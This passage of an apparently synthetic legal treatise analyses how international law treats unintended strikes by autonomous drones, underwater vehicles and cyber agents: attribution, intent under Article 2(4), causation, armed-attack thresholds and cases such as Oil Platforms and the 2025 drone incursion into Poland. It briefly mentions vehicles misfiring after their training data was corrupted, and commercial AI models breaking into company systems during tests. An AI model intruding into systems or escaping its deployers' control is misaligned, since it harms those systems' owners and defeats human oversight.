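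A's other argument is that B coerced it. Under Article 18, a state that coerces another into an act is responsible for that act if it would have been wrongful without the coercion and the coercing state knew the circumstances. A would benefit from this argument because it would direct C's claim to B. But according to the commentary, coercion must force the will of the coerced state and leave it no effective choice but to comply. A's government never faced a choice because it did not know that B had done anything, and Deeks doubts whether a state can be coerced without its knowledge. The knowledge condition is also a difficulty, because B knew that the vehicles might misfire but not that they would hit a cruise ship.

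So the rules written for a state acting under pressure do not quite cover a state that has been deceived. C can still hold B responsible for B's own conduct. Deeks thinks few lawyers would call corrupting the data a use of force in itself, but that the case against B is stronger if B could foresee the missiles. If it could not, B has probably only intervened unlawfully in A's affairs.

### What State C may do before it knows whom to believe

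State C has lost a ship and a naval centre. State A's foreign minister calls to say that the vehicles were A's but that State B had corrupted them. B denies it.

C can defend itself against the vehicles and their missiles without deciding who is lying. On 19 May 2026 a Romanian jet on NATO's Baltic patrol shot down a likely Ukrainian drone over Estonia, although Estonia did not regard Ukraine as an enemy. Latvia sent an interceptor after a drone on 27 November without knowing whose it was (Cole 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*). C can also move its ships away and escort those that remain.

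Even if A is telling the truth, its other vehicles may make the same mistake, because all of them may have been trained on the same data. C should demand that A switch off the whole fleet and disclose where the vehicles are. Compliance would not prove A's story, since a guilty government might also stop after one attack, but refusal would be much stronger evidence against it.

Bombing A's naval bases is harder to justify. Deeks argues that if C believes A's account, it should conclude that responding with force is unnecessary. She expects A to contact C immediately and perhaps to open its forensic records. While C is unsure, it has good reason to wait for those records as long as no further attack seems to be coming, since B may have been hoping for a war between A and C.

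C has even less reason to act against B, since it has only A's word. C can put the accusation to B and ask allies what their intelligence services know. If C retaliates, even without force, and A invented the story, C will have wronged an innocent state.

C can still make claims early. Latvia protested within hours of the Rēzekne fire, on a ground that did not depend on whether Russia had aimed the drone. C can tell both A and B that it reserves its rights against them. If both are responsible for the same wrong, Article 47 lets C claim against each, though it cannot recover more than it lost. C should begin with A, which admits that the vehicles were its own and has the burden of proving that B corrupted them.

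## Deciding whether an unintended strike is a use of force

In the border-post case, the shots that killed two guards count as the conduct of the state that deployed the patrol drone. The struck state still has to show that this conduct broke an obligation, and the most important one is the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. The deploying state will reply that it cannot have broken that ban because nobody meant to shoot anyone.

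The International Law Commission left each rule to define its own mental element. According to its commentary, if a rule has none, "it is only the act of a State that matters". Article 2(4) does not mention intention. If it nevertheless requires a state to have acted deliberately or carelessly, it is a rule of *subjective responsibility*. Under *objective responsibility*, a state breaks the rule by doing what it forbids, even if the state neither meant to nor was careless.

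Some harm also has to occur. Buchan takes "force" to mean violence, so a state must use a weapon that harms people, property or infrastructure. If a drone strays over a border and flies home, its flight violates the neighbour's sovereignty but is not a use of force. Lawyers dispute how much harm is enough. Tom Ruys thinks the ban covers even minor armed clashes between two states, while Buchan would exclude trivial incidents because accusing a state of using force is so serious. A growing number of states also count damage to data or networks if it is comparable to a physical attack. The deaths of two guards would almost certainly be enough harm on any of these views, so the dispute over the border post is about intention.

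### Three kinds of intention

Lawyers who say that Article 2(4) requires intention can mean quite different things, which Buchan separates:

- *Specific intent*: the state must mean to hit a particular target in another state, and must hit it.
- *Hostile intent*: the state must mean to use force against a particular state. Hitting the wrong target in that state is still a breach.
- *General intent*: the state must mean to use force against someone. It is then responsible wherever the force lands.

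Suppose a government sends an armed drone to destroy a radar on its eastern neighbour's coast. The table shows how the result changes with the type of error.

| What goes wrong | Specific intent | Hostile intent | General intent | Objective responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software mistakes a fish cannery in the eastern neighbour for the radar | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach, if the state caused the harm |
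| Navigation fails and the drone hits a customs post in a southern neighbour | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach, if the state caused the harm |
| Weeks earlier, with no mission planned, a fault fires the drone's missile into the eastern neighbour | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach, if the state caused the harm |

Requiring specific intent is unattractive because it would excuse the attacker in the cannery case for bad aim. The faulty missile, which resembles the one India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022, is a breach only under objective responsibility.

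A state has hostile intent if it is virtually certain that its operation will cause violence in the other state, even if violence is not the aim. But a government that knows its drone occasionally misidentifies targets is not virtually certain that the drone will do so on any particular flight.

The border post is harder to classify, because nobody launched a strike. A state has no mind, so the intention must belong to a person acting for it, and the obvious candidate is the officer who armed the drone six weeks earlier. The officer meant it to fire on vehicles carrying heavy guns. One could argue that the officer intended to use force and the software got the target wrong, which would satisfy general intent. One could also argue that the officer intended force only on the home side of the border, which would make the shots closer to a malfunction.

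The first reading is better because the officer set the conditions for firing. Mistaking a floodlight for a gun is an error about the target, unlike an electrical fault that launches a missile without any choice of target. Hostile intent would still be missing unless the officer had written the target profile with the neighbour's army in mind.

### The case for hostile intent

Most writers on the law of force think Article 2(4) requires intention, and those who specify a kind generally choose hostile intent. Olivier Corten and Christian Henderson argue directly for this requirement. Pobjie's *Prohibited Force* (2024) instead concludes that a coercive or hostile intent is an "indicative element" of a use of force, which points towards a breach but is not strictly required.

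One argument that an unintended strike is not a use of force starts from the 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact, in which states renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". On this view, the Pact covered only deliberate wars, because a state cannot pursue a policy by accident, and the UN Charter's ban has the same limit because it succeeded the Pact. Buchan replies that the Charter forbids "force" rather than "war", and that its ban extends to any force inconsistent with the UN's purposes. The reply is convincing, because a broader rule need not keep the limits of the one it replaced.

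Henderson's main argument links force to the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice said that coercion is particularly obvious when an intervention uses force. If force is a kind of intervention, and intervention requires coercion, then force must be intentional, because coercion can hardly be unintentional. Buchan answers that the two rules have since separated, so that the rule against intervention now forbids coercion and the rule against force forbids violence. A plausible example is a government that sends troops to rescue its citizens from a riot abroad. It may well be using force, even though it does not want the host state to change any policy.

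A similar argument starts from the words "threat or use of force" in Article 2(4). A state cannot threaten another without meaning to, so supporters of a hostile intent requirement infer that using force requires intention as well. The Court has said that the two notions "stand together", but it meant that a threat is illegal if the force threatened would be illegal. A threat requires intention because it is a message, but a missile can kill people without anyone intending it.

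The strongest argument that an unintended strike is not a use of force is how states behave after accidents. In the 1960s Swiss artillery fired five shells into Liechtenstein during an exercise, and a pilot from the United Arab Republic mistakenly attacked the Federation of South Arabia. No state invoked Article 2(4) in either case. Corten also notes that the states negotiating the 1974 Definition of Aggression agreed that a mistake could not be aggression. But aggression is only the gravest form of force, and states can have other reasons for staying silent. Liechtenstein, for example, had little to gain from accusing Switzerland of violating the Charter.

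### The embassy in Belgrade

Both sides of this debate rely on the same incident. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring more than 20. The crew had used a CIA map that officials had reviewed in 1997 and 1998 without noticing that the embassy had moved in 1996. The crew meant to bomb the building but not to attack China, so the United States used force against China under a general-intent rule but not under a hostile-intent rule.

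The Security Council met a few hours later. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *4000th Meeting* (1999), China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, called the bombing "a gross violation of China's sovereignty", a breach of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations and a war crime. China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force, and those who think a use of force requires hostile intent infer that China did not think the ban applied.

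Buchan reads the debate the other way. China called the bombing a blatant transgression of international law "whether deliberate or not". Russia called it a flagrant violation of the Charter, and Iraq said the "barbaric act" had violated the Charter too. Buchan argues that when one state bombs another's embassy and governments call this a breach of the Charter, they probably mean Article 2(4). He considers whether these governments might have been relying on general intent, or on American negligence over the map, but prefers objective responsibility because none of them made its condemnation depend on fault.

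The records support him less than this suggests. His quotations come from the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999), a press summary. In the verbatim record, Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, made the remark about the Charter while condemning NATO's whole campaign, before turning to the embassy as "a new tragedy". Russia considered all the bombing unlawful, so the remark is little evidence of how it would classify an accident. China said "whether deliberate or not" in reply to the argument that an unintentional bombing did not breach the convention on diplomatic protection. Iraq's statement fits his reading best, but Iraq was complaining of American and British attacks on its own territory and had reason to choose the harshest words.

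The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, came closest to stating the opposite view. He said that because nobody had deliberately targeted the embassy, the accident had not breached its immunity, let alone been "an attack on the integrity of the country concerned". His wording echoes the Charter's phrase "territorial integrity". But the Netherlands was taking part in the air strikes, and no other state made the point so clearly that night.

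A week later, the Council expressed "deep distress and concern" and called for a thorough NATO investigation (United Nations, 1999). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that it was suspending high-level military exchanges with the United States and postponing talks on arms control. The episode is weak evidence for either theory, because a government can be furious about an accidental strike and insist on legal responsibility without deciding whether the strike was "force".

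Courts have not resolved whether an unintended strike is a use of force. When Cameroon complained that Nigerian troops had occupied the Bakassi Peninsula, Nigeria pleaded an "honest belief" that the territory was its own, or at least a "reasonable mistake". In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that the peninsula belonged to Cameroon, but did not decide whether Nigeria had breached Article 2(4). Iran had earlier argued before the Court that mistaking the identity of Iran Air 655 would not have made it any less unlawful for the United States to shoot it down.

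### The case for objective responsibility

Buchan's best evidence comes from the statements many governments have published over the past decade or so on how international law applies to cyber operations. He finds none that requires a state to have caused violent effects intentionally or negligently. Australia and New Zealand count effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union refers to "expected" effects. In 2012 the United States listed intent among the factors to consider, but did not make it a condition.

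The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* reaches the same conclusion. Stuxnet also spread to computers outside Iran, without harming them. The paper argues that if it had wrecked equipment there, that would have been a use of force against those countries even though nobody intended it, but not an unlawful intervention, because nobody was trying to coerce them. The distinction is sensible, but the paper overstates its support when it says that lawyers do not generally regard intention as part of the ban on force, citing Corten, who is a leading supporter of requiring intention.

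The cyber statements are good evidence that a use of force does not require hostile intent. A state that releases spying software that it should expect to crash a neighbour's power grid has no hostile intent in the relevant sense, yet Australia's wording appears to cover the crash. But the statements all concern operations that somebody chose to carry out, and they do not clearly cover a missile that leaves its rail because of a short circuit. The argument also relies on what governments left out of their statements, which is the same weakness Buchan finds in the other side's use of China's silence.

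The practical arguments against requiring intention are stronger. If the ban covers only intended strikes, a warship's automated defences can shoot down the wrong country's aircraft, or a program meant to guard its own network can attack someone else's, without breaching the ban. Intention is also hard to prove against a government. Ian Brownlie, whose 1963 book rejected the requirement, called the search for a state's aggressive intention "something of a chimera". Marques adds that with machine learning the information needed to reconstruct an intention may not exist.

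Buchan also cites the drafters of the Charter, who spoke of an "absolute all-inclusive prohibition". This is less persuasive because he rejects the conclusion of other writers who use the same phrase to argue that the ban covers even trivial force.

Most scholars still favour requiring some form of intention, and no court has rejected that requirement. An adviser can fairly describe objective responsibility as a serious view with growing support, but not as settled law.

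### Causation as the limit

Buchan limits objective responsibility, which might otherwise make a state liable for anything that follows from its conduct, by asking the two causal questions from the border-post case. Lawyers call these *factual causation* (would the harm have happened without the state's conduct?) and *legal causation* (is the connection close enough to make responsibility fair?). Most of the case law on both concerns how much compensation a state owes after a breach, but he uses it to decide whether there was a breach at all.

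The first question, which lawyers call the "but for" test, is whether the harm would have happened without the state's act. If a state deploys a drone with faulty recognition software and the drone destroys the wrong building, the state is a factual cause, because the harm would not have happened without the deployment. More than one state can be a factual cause. If a drone crashes only because one state launched it and another jammed it, both states are factual causes of the crash.

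The "but for" test fails when several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose three states separately release autonomous programs into a country's military communications network on the same night, and any one of the programs would have shut it down. The network would have failed without any given state's program, so under the test none of the three states caused the failure.

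Some domestic legal systems resolve this by asking whether the conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. The first state's program and the network's weak defences are together enough to shut the network down, but the weak defences alone are not, so the first state is a cause. The other two states are causes by the same reasoning. Buchan finds little sign that international courts or governments have adopted this test, and on the existing approach he would not hold any of the three responsible for a use of force. That result is hard to defend, since each state would escape responsibility only because the others had attacked too.

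Legal causation has no single test. Suppose an intelligence service releases a program that disables a neighbour's gas pipeline. A power station that depends on the gas shuts down, a hospital loses electricity, and four patients die.

A test of directness would probably count the damage to the pipeline but not the deaths. The International Court of Justice used this kind of test in Bosnia's case against Serbia, where it looked for a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and the injury. The Tallinn Manual and Norway both treat directness as a factor in deciding whether a cyber operation is a use of force. The test is easy to apply, but it excludes much of the harm that makes attacks on networks dangerous.

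A *proximity* test counts effects further down the causal chain. The United States said in 2012 and again in 2021 that a cyber operation is a use of force if it "proximately" results in death, injury or significant destruction. But nobody can say in advance which effects are too remote to count. One lawyer could count only the damage to the power station while another also counted the harm at the hospital, and neither would be clearly wrong.

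The *reasonable foreseeability* test is whether a reasonable state in the same position would have expected the harm. Australia, New Zealand and the African Union use versions of it. In the pipeline case, the result would depend on what the service should have known, such as whether the power station had another fuel supply and whether the hospital had working generators. Buchan prefers this test because a government can apply it before acting and others can apply it afterwards. Many states have not chosen a test. Austria, for example, refers to activity that "leads to" harm, while Denmark, Estonia and the Czech Republic refer to operations that "result in" it.

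Foreseeability differs from negligence, at least in theory, because a state that takes reasonable care is not negligent but is still responsible for harm it should have expected. Buchan gives the example of a Stuxnet-like program that a technician accidentally carries out of the target plant. The state that planted the program is responsible for damage elsewhere, even if it took reasonable steps to contain the program, because it can expect secret malware to escape. However, a state is not responsible for a use of force if its surveillance drone crashes in freak weather after a good forecast.

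His test is harder to distinguish from negligence in other examples. When a third party hacks a system, he asks whether the deploying state had tested it thoroughly and was reasonably confident that it was secure, which are both questions about care. The weather example raises another doubt. He would call the crash a use of force if the forecast had been bad, but he also says that force requires a weapon, and an unarmed surveillance drone that falls on a house looks more like an air accident than an act of violence.

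### When the system is unpredictable

Foreseeability is hardest to apply to a system that everyone knows will sometimes behave unexpectedly. The result depends on how a lawyer describes the error. Any developer would have said that a patrol drone might shoot at something it should not, so under that broad description every error was foreseeable. But perhaps nobody could have predicted that the drone would mistake a floodlight on a truck for a heavy gun, and under that narrow description the state is not responsible. A deploying state will therefore prefer the narrow description.

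Buchan argues that states should not deploy AI systems unless they are reasonably confident how those systems will behave. If a state deploys one without that confidence, he would hold it responsible for any violence that follows, because a reasonable state would have seen that violence was possible. A government therefore could not use its own ignorance as a defence. He applies the same rule to software that develops the ability to attack without its developers intending it, although he wrote that the technology was not yet that advanced. Since then, commercial models have broken into real companies' systems during tests, so a government that released a similar agent could not plausibly claim that it could not have imagined an escape.

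The solution works less well for a thoroughly tested system that still makes rare mistakes. Suppose testing shows that the patrol drone will mistakenly fire across the border at one in every 2,000 objects it classifies, and it classifies ten objects on each patrol. The chance of a mistaken shot on any one patrol is about 0.5 per cent, so no reasonable officer would expect one on that patrol. But if the border force flies 300 patrols a year, the chance of at least one mistaken shot during the year is about 78 per cent.

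Whether the shooting was foreseeable therefore depends on whether the adviser looks at one flight or the whole year. The year makes more sense, because the government approved a programme of patrols knowing the drone's error rate. The adviser should also describe the error broadly enough to match what the government knew, which was that the drone would sometimes shoot the wrong thing.

The objection is that this comes close to strict liability, under which a state answers for all the harm it causes, because any large fleet will eventually make a mistake. Buchan rejects strict liability and thinks that asking what a reasonable state would expect is enough to avoid it. That may not be enough for a fleet with a known error rate. The test still protects a state whose drone fails in a way that neither testing nor previous use had suggested. Perhaps a state that knowingly accepts a small risk of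 killing people in neighbouring states should not get more protection than that.

### What the struck state can claim

If Article 2(4) requires hostile intent, the border-post shooting was probably not a use of force. The struck state can still claim a violation of its sovereignty, which does not require intention, and demand reparation. But it cannot claim a breach of the ban on force, in which other governments would also have a legal interest because each state owes that obligation to all the others. A strike that is not a use of force cannot be an armed attack, so the struck state could not use force in self-defence. Even if the strike was a use of force, some lawyers would say it must also have been intentional to count as an armed attack.

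If general intent is enough, the struck state needs to know what the officer set the drone to do. A launch log showing that the drone was in an automatic firing mode would support its case, while evidence of a short circuit would weaken it.

Under objective responsibility, the deploying state's test results, error rates and any earlier incidents are the important evidence, because they show what it should have expected. The deploying state holds most of this evidence, but the struck state can create some. If the struck state sends a written account of the floodlight incident and asks its neighbour to ground the drones, the neighbour cannot call a second shooting unforeseeable.

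The government should therefore begin its first protest with the violation of sovereignty, as China did, and state that the violation does not depend on whether the shooting was deliberate. It can then add that the shooting was also a use of force. Before the minister signs, the adviser should find out how often the government's own drones make mistakes near a border, because other states will hold it to the same standard.

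## Deciding whether the strike is an armed attack

If the struck state persuades other governments that the shooting at its border post was a use of force, it has a strong claim for reparation. It may still have no right to shoot back, because on the majority view only the graver uses of force are armed attacks. Lawyers call this the gap between a use of force and an armed attack.

### The gap and how to measure it

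The International Court of Justice adopted this view in Nicaragua's case against the United States, and lawyers still use its test of *scale and effects*. The Court held that a state sending armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the operation's scale and effects would have made it one had regular troops carried it out. A "mere frontier incident" does not qualify.

The Court gave no figures for scale or effects. Scale is usually taken to mean how much force the attacker used, over what area and for how long, and effects to mean the resulting deaths, injuries and destruction. The African Union's 2024 position on cyber operations, which Buchan quotes, is easier to apply. It lists how long the operation lasted, what it hit and where, which weapons it used and how much damage it did. Buchan uses these factors to separate serious uses of force from trivial ones, but an adviser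 can also use them to assess whether a strike reaches the higher threshold of an armed attack.

In 2005 the commission that arbitrated claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia found that local clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even if soldiers died. By that standard the border-post shooting probably was not an armed attack, since one drone fired in one place and killed two guards. The strike on the radar station is harder to classify, because it killed four technicians and the loss of the station may leave the state unable to detect further attacks. The strike that burned the fuel depot, in which eight munitions killed eleven workers, probably was an armed attack.

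The United States treats every use of force as an armed attack, according to Just Security's *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia's Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (2025). The article sides with the Court in rejecting this view and reports that most states do too. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, defended the American view in 2004 by arguing that a threshold for self-defence encourages aggressors to make a series of small attacks, hoping that nobody may lawfully resist.

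Cheap drones have strengthened Taft's argument by making a long series of small attacks easy to mount. But the gap also protects against accidental war. If one drone mistakes a shed for a target and burns it down, the shed owner's government deserves compensation, but letting it bomb the drone's base seems to benefit no one. On the American view, only the requirements of necessity and proportionality would prevent this. Judge Simma proposed a middle course in 2003, under which a state could use limited defensive force against smaller attacks, but the Court has not adopted it.

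### Oil Platforms

The case that bears most directly on machine errors arose from the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. Both sides laid mines in the Persian Gulf, and neutral shipping suffered heavily. Some Kuwaiti tankers sailed under the American flag and under American naval escort. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of these tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, near a Kuwaiti oil terminal, damaging the ship and injuring six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran. Three days later the US Navy warned workers on Iran's Reshadat oil platforms to leave, then almost completely destroyed one platform and severely damaged another.

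On 14 April 1988 the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine east of Bahrain. The explosion injured ten sailors, but the ship stayed afloat. Four days later American forces attacked two more Iranian oil complexes in a larger operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. The United States reported both responses to the Security Council as self-defence.

Iran sued under a 1955 friendship treaty that protected freedom of commerce between the two countries. The United States relied on a clause allowing measures necessary to protect essential security interests. The International Court of Justice (2003) held that this clause could not excuse an unlawful use of force, so it had to decide whether the United States had suffered an armed attack. It found that the United States had not shown this, but Iran won no compensation because the Court also found no interference with trade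 between the two countries.

The United States' claim over the *Sea Isle City* failed because it did not prove that Iran had fired the missile. It had no fragments of the missile, and its satellite pictures were unclear. Its main witness, a Kuwaiti officer, described the missile's flight ten years later, and the Arabic version of his statement left out the direction. Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile to draw other countries into the war. The Court did not have to decide which country was responsible, because the United States had the burden of proof.

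The Court then assumed, for the sake of argument, that Iran was behind every incident on the American list, and asked whether they added up to an armed attack. It reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* and was "simply programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters". The United States had boarded an Iranian vessel, the *Iran Ajr*, that it said was laying mines, but the Court saw no evidence that the minelaying was aimed specifically at the United States. Nor had the United States established that the mine which damaged the *Bridgeton*, another American-flagged ship, was laid specifically to harm that ship or other American vessels. The *Texaco Caribbean* had American owners but flew another flag, so an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States.

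The Court concluded that these incidents, even taken together, were not an armed attack of the gravest kind. It did not rule out that mining a single military vessel "might be sufficient" to trigger self-defence, but the evidence that Iran had laid the mine that struck the *Samuel B. Roberts* was inconclusive.

### Whether the attacker must have aimed at the struck state

The missile in the case worked rather like a modern loitering munition, because the crew chose the area and the missile's guidance equipment found the ship. According to the United States, the type of Silkworm it described flew straight until it neared its objective, then locked on to a target up to 12 degrees on either side of its course.

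If an armed attack must be aimed at the state that suffers it, many machine errors can never be armed attacks, however many people they kill. A state that releases weapons to search for targets over a busy sea could say that it was aiming at nobody in particular. Such a requirement would perversely give victims a weaker right of self-defence against less discriminating weapons.

The passage does not have to mean that. The Court had already rejected the American claim about the *Sea Isle City* for lack of proof, so its remarks about aim gave an additional reason for rejecting it, based on assumed facts. Some of those remarks also concern which state was attacked. A missile strike on an arbitrary ship in Kuwaiti waters might be better described as an attack on Kuwait than on the ship's flag state. Strikes on land rarely raise this difficulty, because the radar station's location shows which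 state was attacked, whatever the drone was looking for.

That reading explains the missile better than it explains the mines. The *Bridgeton* flew the American flag, so there was no doubt about which state the mine had harmed, yet the Court still asked about intention. The Court also asked whether the missile had been aimed at the particular ship, while for the mines an intention to harm any American vessel would apparently have been enough. A deploying state can legitimately cite the Court's paragraph to argue that self-defence against it is unlawful.

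Katie Johnston, by contrast, argues in the International Law Studies symposium that "armed attack" has no subjective element, such as fault or intention. In her view, how or why someone decided to use force does not matter under the law on resorting to force. Artificial intelligence is a means of making such decisions, or of supplying the reasons on which people make them. A mistake by a machine is therefore no more relevant to the threshold than a mistake by a general, and using AI does not by itself change how grave a strike is. She expects most of the legal consequences of AI to appear in other rules, especially attribution, and thinks the standards in the law on force should not be changed in anticipation of them.

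Johnston's view fits the wording of Article 51, which requires only that an armed attack "occurs". It also means that the struck state does not have to prove intent. The view is consistent with the wider shift towards focusing on effects that *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* describes, although that article concerns cyber operations.

Lawyers who think that Article 2(4) covers only hostile force face a problem if they accept Johnston's argument. An accidental strike could then be an armed attack without being a use of force, which is odd if an armed attack is supposed to be the gravest kind of force. They can avoid this by following Tsagourias and treating self-defence as a separate rule about a factual event. The problem doesn't arise under Buchan's objective reading of Article 2(4).

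The table applies both approaches to cases already described. On the American view, each would be an armed attack if it counted as a use of force.

| Strike | Scale and effects alone | If the strike must also be aimed at the struck state |
|---|---|---|
| The border-post shooting | Probably not an armed attack | Not an armed attack |
| The destruction of the radar station | Arguable | Not an armed attack |
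| The poisoned underwater vehicles' strikes on the cruise ship and naval centre | Armed attack | Probably not an armed attack |
| The armed group's attack on the fuel depot | Probably an armed attack | Probably an armed attack |

Most small errors are not grave enough to be armed attacks anyway, so a requirement of aim matters most when an accident does great harm. In the cruise-ship case the requirement would also be dangerous, because the state that had lost the ship could not invoke self-defence against the vehicles still at sea. Johnston has the better argument. If a strike really was an isolated fault, the condition of necessity can still rule out force in reply, because that condition depends on whether more strikes are likely.

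Until a court adopts her view, an adviser should collect any evidence of aim, such as the flight path, the target profile and the deploying state's earlier threats. The argument that the strike was an armed attack is safest if it succeeds under both approaches.

### Adding small strikes together

Suppose 200 small drones cross a border over ten days, and each destroys something worth about €50,000, such as a truck or an electrical transformer. Nobody dies, and the damage comes to €10 million. No single strike comes near the threshold for an armed attack, so unless the struck state takes the American view, it has a right of self-defence only if it may add the strikes together.

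Under the theory of *accumulation of events*, several attacks too small to count individually can together amount to an armed attack. The International Court of Justice has never found an armed attack on this basis, but it has several times reasoned as if it could. In the Nicaragua case it considered whether incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, and said it had too little information to decide. In Oil Platforms it considered the incidents cumulatively before finding that they did not amount to an armed attack. Some governments are more definite. France said in 2019 that cyberattacks below the threshold individually could together reach it if their accumulated effects were grave enough.

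It makes sense to add strikes together only if the same actor, or actors working together, carried them out. If radar tracks and wreckage tie 140 of the 200 drones to the neighbouring state and nobody can say who sent the other 60, the victim state can rely on only €7 million of damage. A long list of incidents also helps little if each one is weak. In Oil Platforms, the American list included a ship that did not fly the American flag, alleged shots at helicopters for which the Court found no persuasive evidence, and mines whose purpose was uncertain.

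The drones' autonomy raises a further difficulty, because 200 strikes need not come from 200 decisions. The neighbour's commanders may have ordered a campaign, in which case the strikes are easy to treat as one operation. Or all the drones may share a target profile that mistakes ordinary trucks for missile launchers. On Johnston's approach, the mistake does not affect whether the strikes together are grave enough to be an armed attack. A lawyer who requires deliberate targeting would say they are only accidents, but that becomes unconvincing once the struck state has complained and the neighbour goes on launching.

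It is doubtful whether €10 million in damage is enough for an armed attack, since a single warehouse fire can cost as much. Money is also a poor measure of gravity. If the drones burned parked trucks across a large country, many lawyers would call the campaign unlawful harassment but not an armed attack. If they destroyed 200 transformers and left a region without heating in January, the harm would go far beyond the cost of repairs. The struck state should therefore record what each strike disabled as well as what it cost.

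No rule identifies the day on which the accumulated damage amounts to an armed attack. The damage is €2 million on the second evening and €10 million on the tenth. A state that waits has a stronger claim than one that acts early, so it must absorb damage to gain the right to stop it. This is the best practical argument for the American view. The claim in this example is arguable but not secure, and proof of a single plan would strengthen it considerably.

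### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks are also usually judged by their scale and effects. Using a program to open a dam's floodgates and drown a village would be an armed attack if a bombing with the same result would be. The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, but only some of them thought that the damage to Iran's centrifuges amounted to an armed attack.

Governments disagree most about operations that cause no physical damage. Buchan lists Norway, the Netherlands, Denmark and France among the states open to treating severe economic harm as a use of force. He disagrees with them because he thinks the ban on force is about violence. Even if economic harm can be a use of force, it must be graver to count as an armed attack. In its 2019 statement, France referred to substantial loss of life, or considerable physical or economic damage.

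Whether a cyber operation is an armed attack also depends on which indirect effects the adviser counts. In the earlier pipeline example, the direct damage to the pipeline is unlikely to be enough on its own, but the claim is much stronger if the four hospital deaths count too. An agent that moves between networks for weeks makes the operation harder to classify, because the victim may have to decide before it knows all the effects.

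### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, while Russia was attacking Ukraine with more than 400 drones, Poland recorded 19 entries into its airspace. *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025) gives Prime Minister Donald Tusk's figure of 21 drones, most of which came from Belarus, while the Just Security article gives more than 24. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. Nobody died, but falling debris, probably from a NATO interceptor, damaged a house near Lublin.

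The drones followed routes that their crews had programmed, so they were not autonomous systems. But a state that finds self-targeting munitions over its territory that have not yet destroyed anything would also have to decide whether this is an armed attack.

Russia's intentions are disputed. Tusk said the incursion was no mistake, and Poland called it an attack in its letter to the Security Council. Russia denied targeting Poland, and official American statements also differed from Tusk's. The chief of the Belarusian general staff blamed the incursion on Russian and Ukrainian jamming.

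An essay in the New England Review sets out the evidence that the incursion was deliberate. Russia normally launches armed, reconnaissance and decoy drones together, so interference should have pushed a mixture of types off course, but the wreckage in Poland was all of one unarmed type. Some drones flew more than 150 miles into the country, some stayed for up to seven hours, and several appeared near military sites or supply hubs. Drift does not easily explain why they flew so far or stayed so long. The evidence about drone types is weaker, because other accounts list attack drones as well as decoys. If every drone was an unarmed decoy, the incursion looks more like a deliberate test of Poland's defences and less like an armed attack.

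Lawyers classified the night in at least four ways:

- In Völkerrechtsblog's *Testing NATO’s Resolve* (2025), Vanessa Vohs argues that military drones over foreign territory are at least a threat of force, and so breach Article 2(4), but that this incursion was not an armed attack. Unarmed drones would only have violated Polish sovereignty.
- Juraj Majcin, in the European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* (2025), considers the shootdowns self-defence. Russia was bombarding Ukrainian cities with armed drones at the time, and Poland could not know until impact whether these were armed. He does not extend this to the three Russian fighter jets that entered Estonian airspace on 19 September, which in his view used force without making an armed attack.
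- The Just Security article goes further and would have found it reasonable to treat the drones, the jets and a single drone over Romania as armed attacks, whatever Russia intended. Its author thinks that a state which rattles its sabre should bear the risk that others misread it.
- If force requires harm, as Buchan argues, the flights were at most an unlawful threat. He points out that in 1960 the Security Council rejected a Soviet proposal to condemn an American spy plane's flight as aggression.

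Majcin and the Just Security author start from what Poland could reasonably have believed at the time, while Vohs and Buchan start from what the drones were and what they did. The scale and effects test measures what happened. By morning the reported damage was one house, probably hit by the defenders, so on that test no armed attack had taken place. The reasonable-belief approach makes more sense as an argument about an attack that seemed to be under way, and it needs some account of how much a government must know before it acts on appearances. The pilot of a crewed jet can answer a radio call or turn back when told to, but there may be nobody to contact about a drone.

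Whether the incursion was an armed attack mattered less for the shootdowns than one might think from the argument over it, because a state has other legal grounds for destroying an intruding drone over its own territory. It would have mattered a great deal if Poland had wanted to bomb the launch sites in Belarus or had called on its allies for collective defence.

Poland instead asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any ally may do when it considers its territory, independence or security under threat. Article 5, the mutual defence commitment, requires an armed attack. Poland's choice was not an admission that none had occurred, since a government may avoid Article 5 because it fears escalation or doubts that every ally would agree. A government that wants to keep its legal options open can ask for consultations and state in the same letter that it has not yet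 decided whether the incursion was an armed attack.

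## Acting before an autonomous attack arrives

Some lawyers defended Poland's shootdowns by pointing to what Poland could reasonably have feared that night. A state rarely needs that argument over its own territory, but it needs one if it wants to hit armed drones while they are still on a neighbour's airfield, or to act on intelligence that a swarm will fly on a particular day. *Anticipatory self-defence* is force against an attack that has not begun but that the defender believes is imminent. Lawyers disagree about whether it is lawful, and those who accept it disagree about what "imminent" means.

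### The Caroline and the words of the Charter

In December 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the Niagara River, and an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, brought them men and supplies. British forces crossed the river at night, set fire to the boat where it was moored on the American side and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died. Britain called the raid self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted this test and said the raid had met it.

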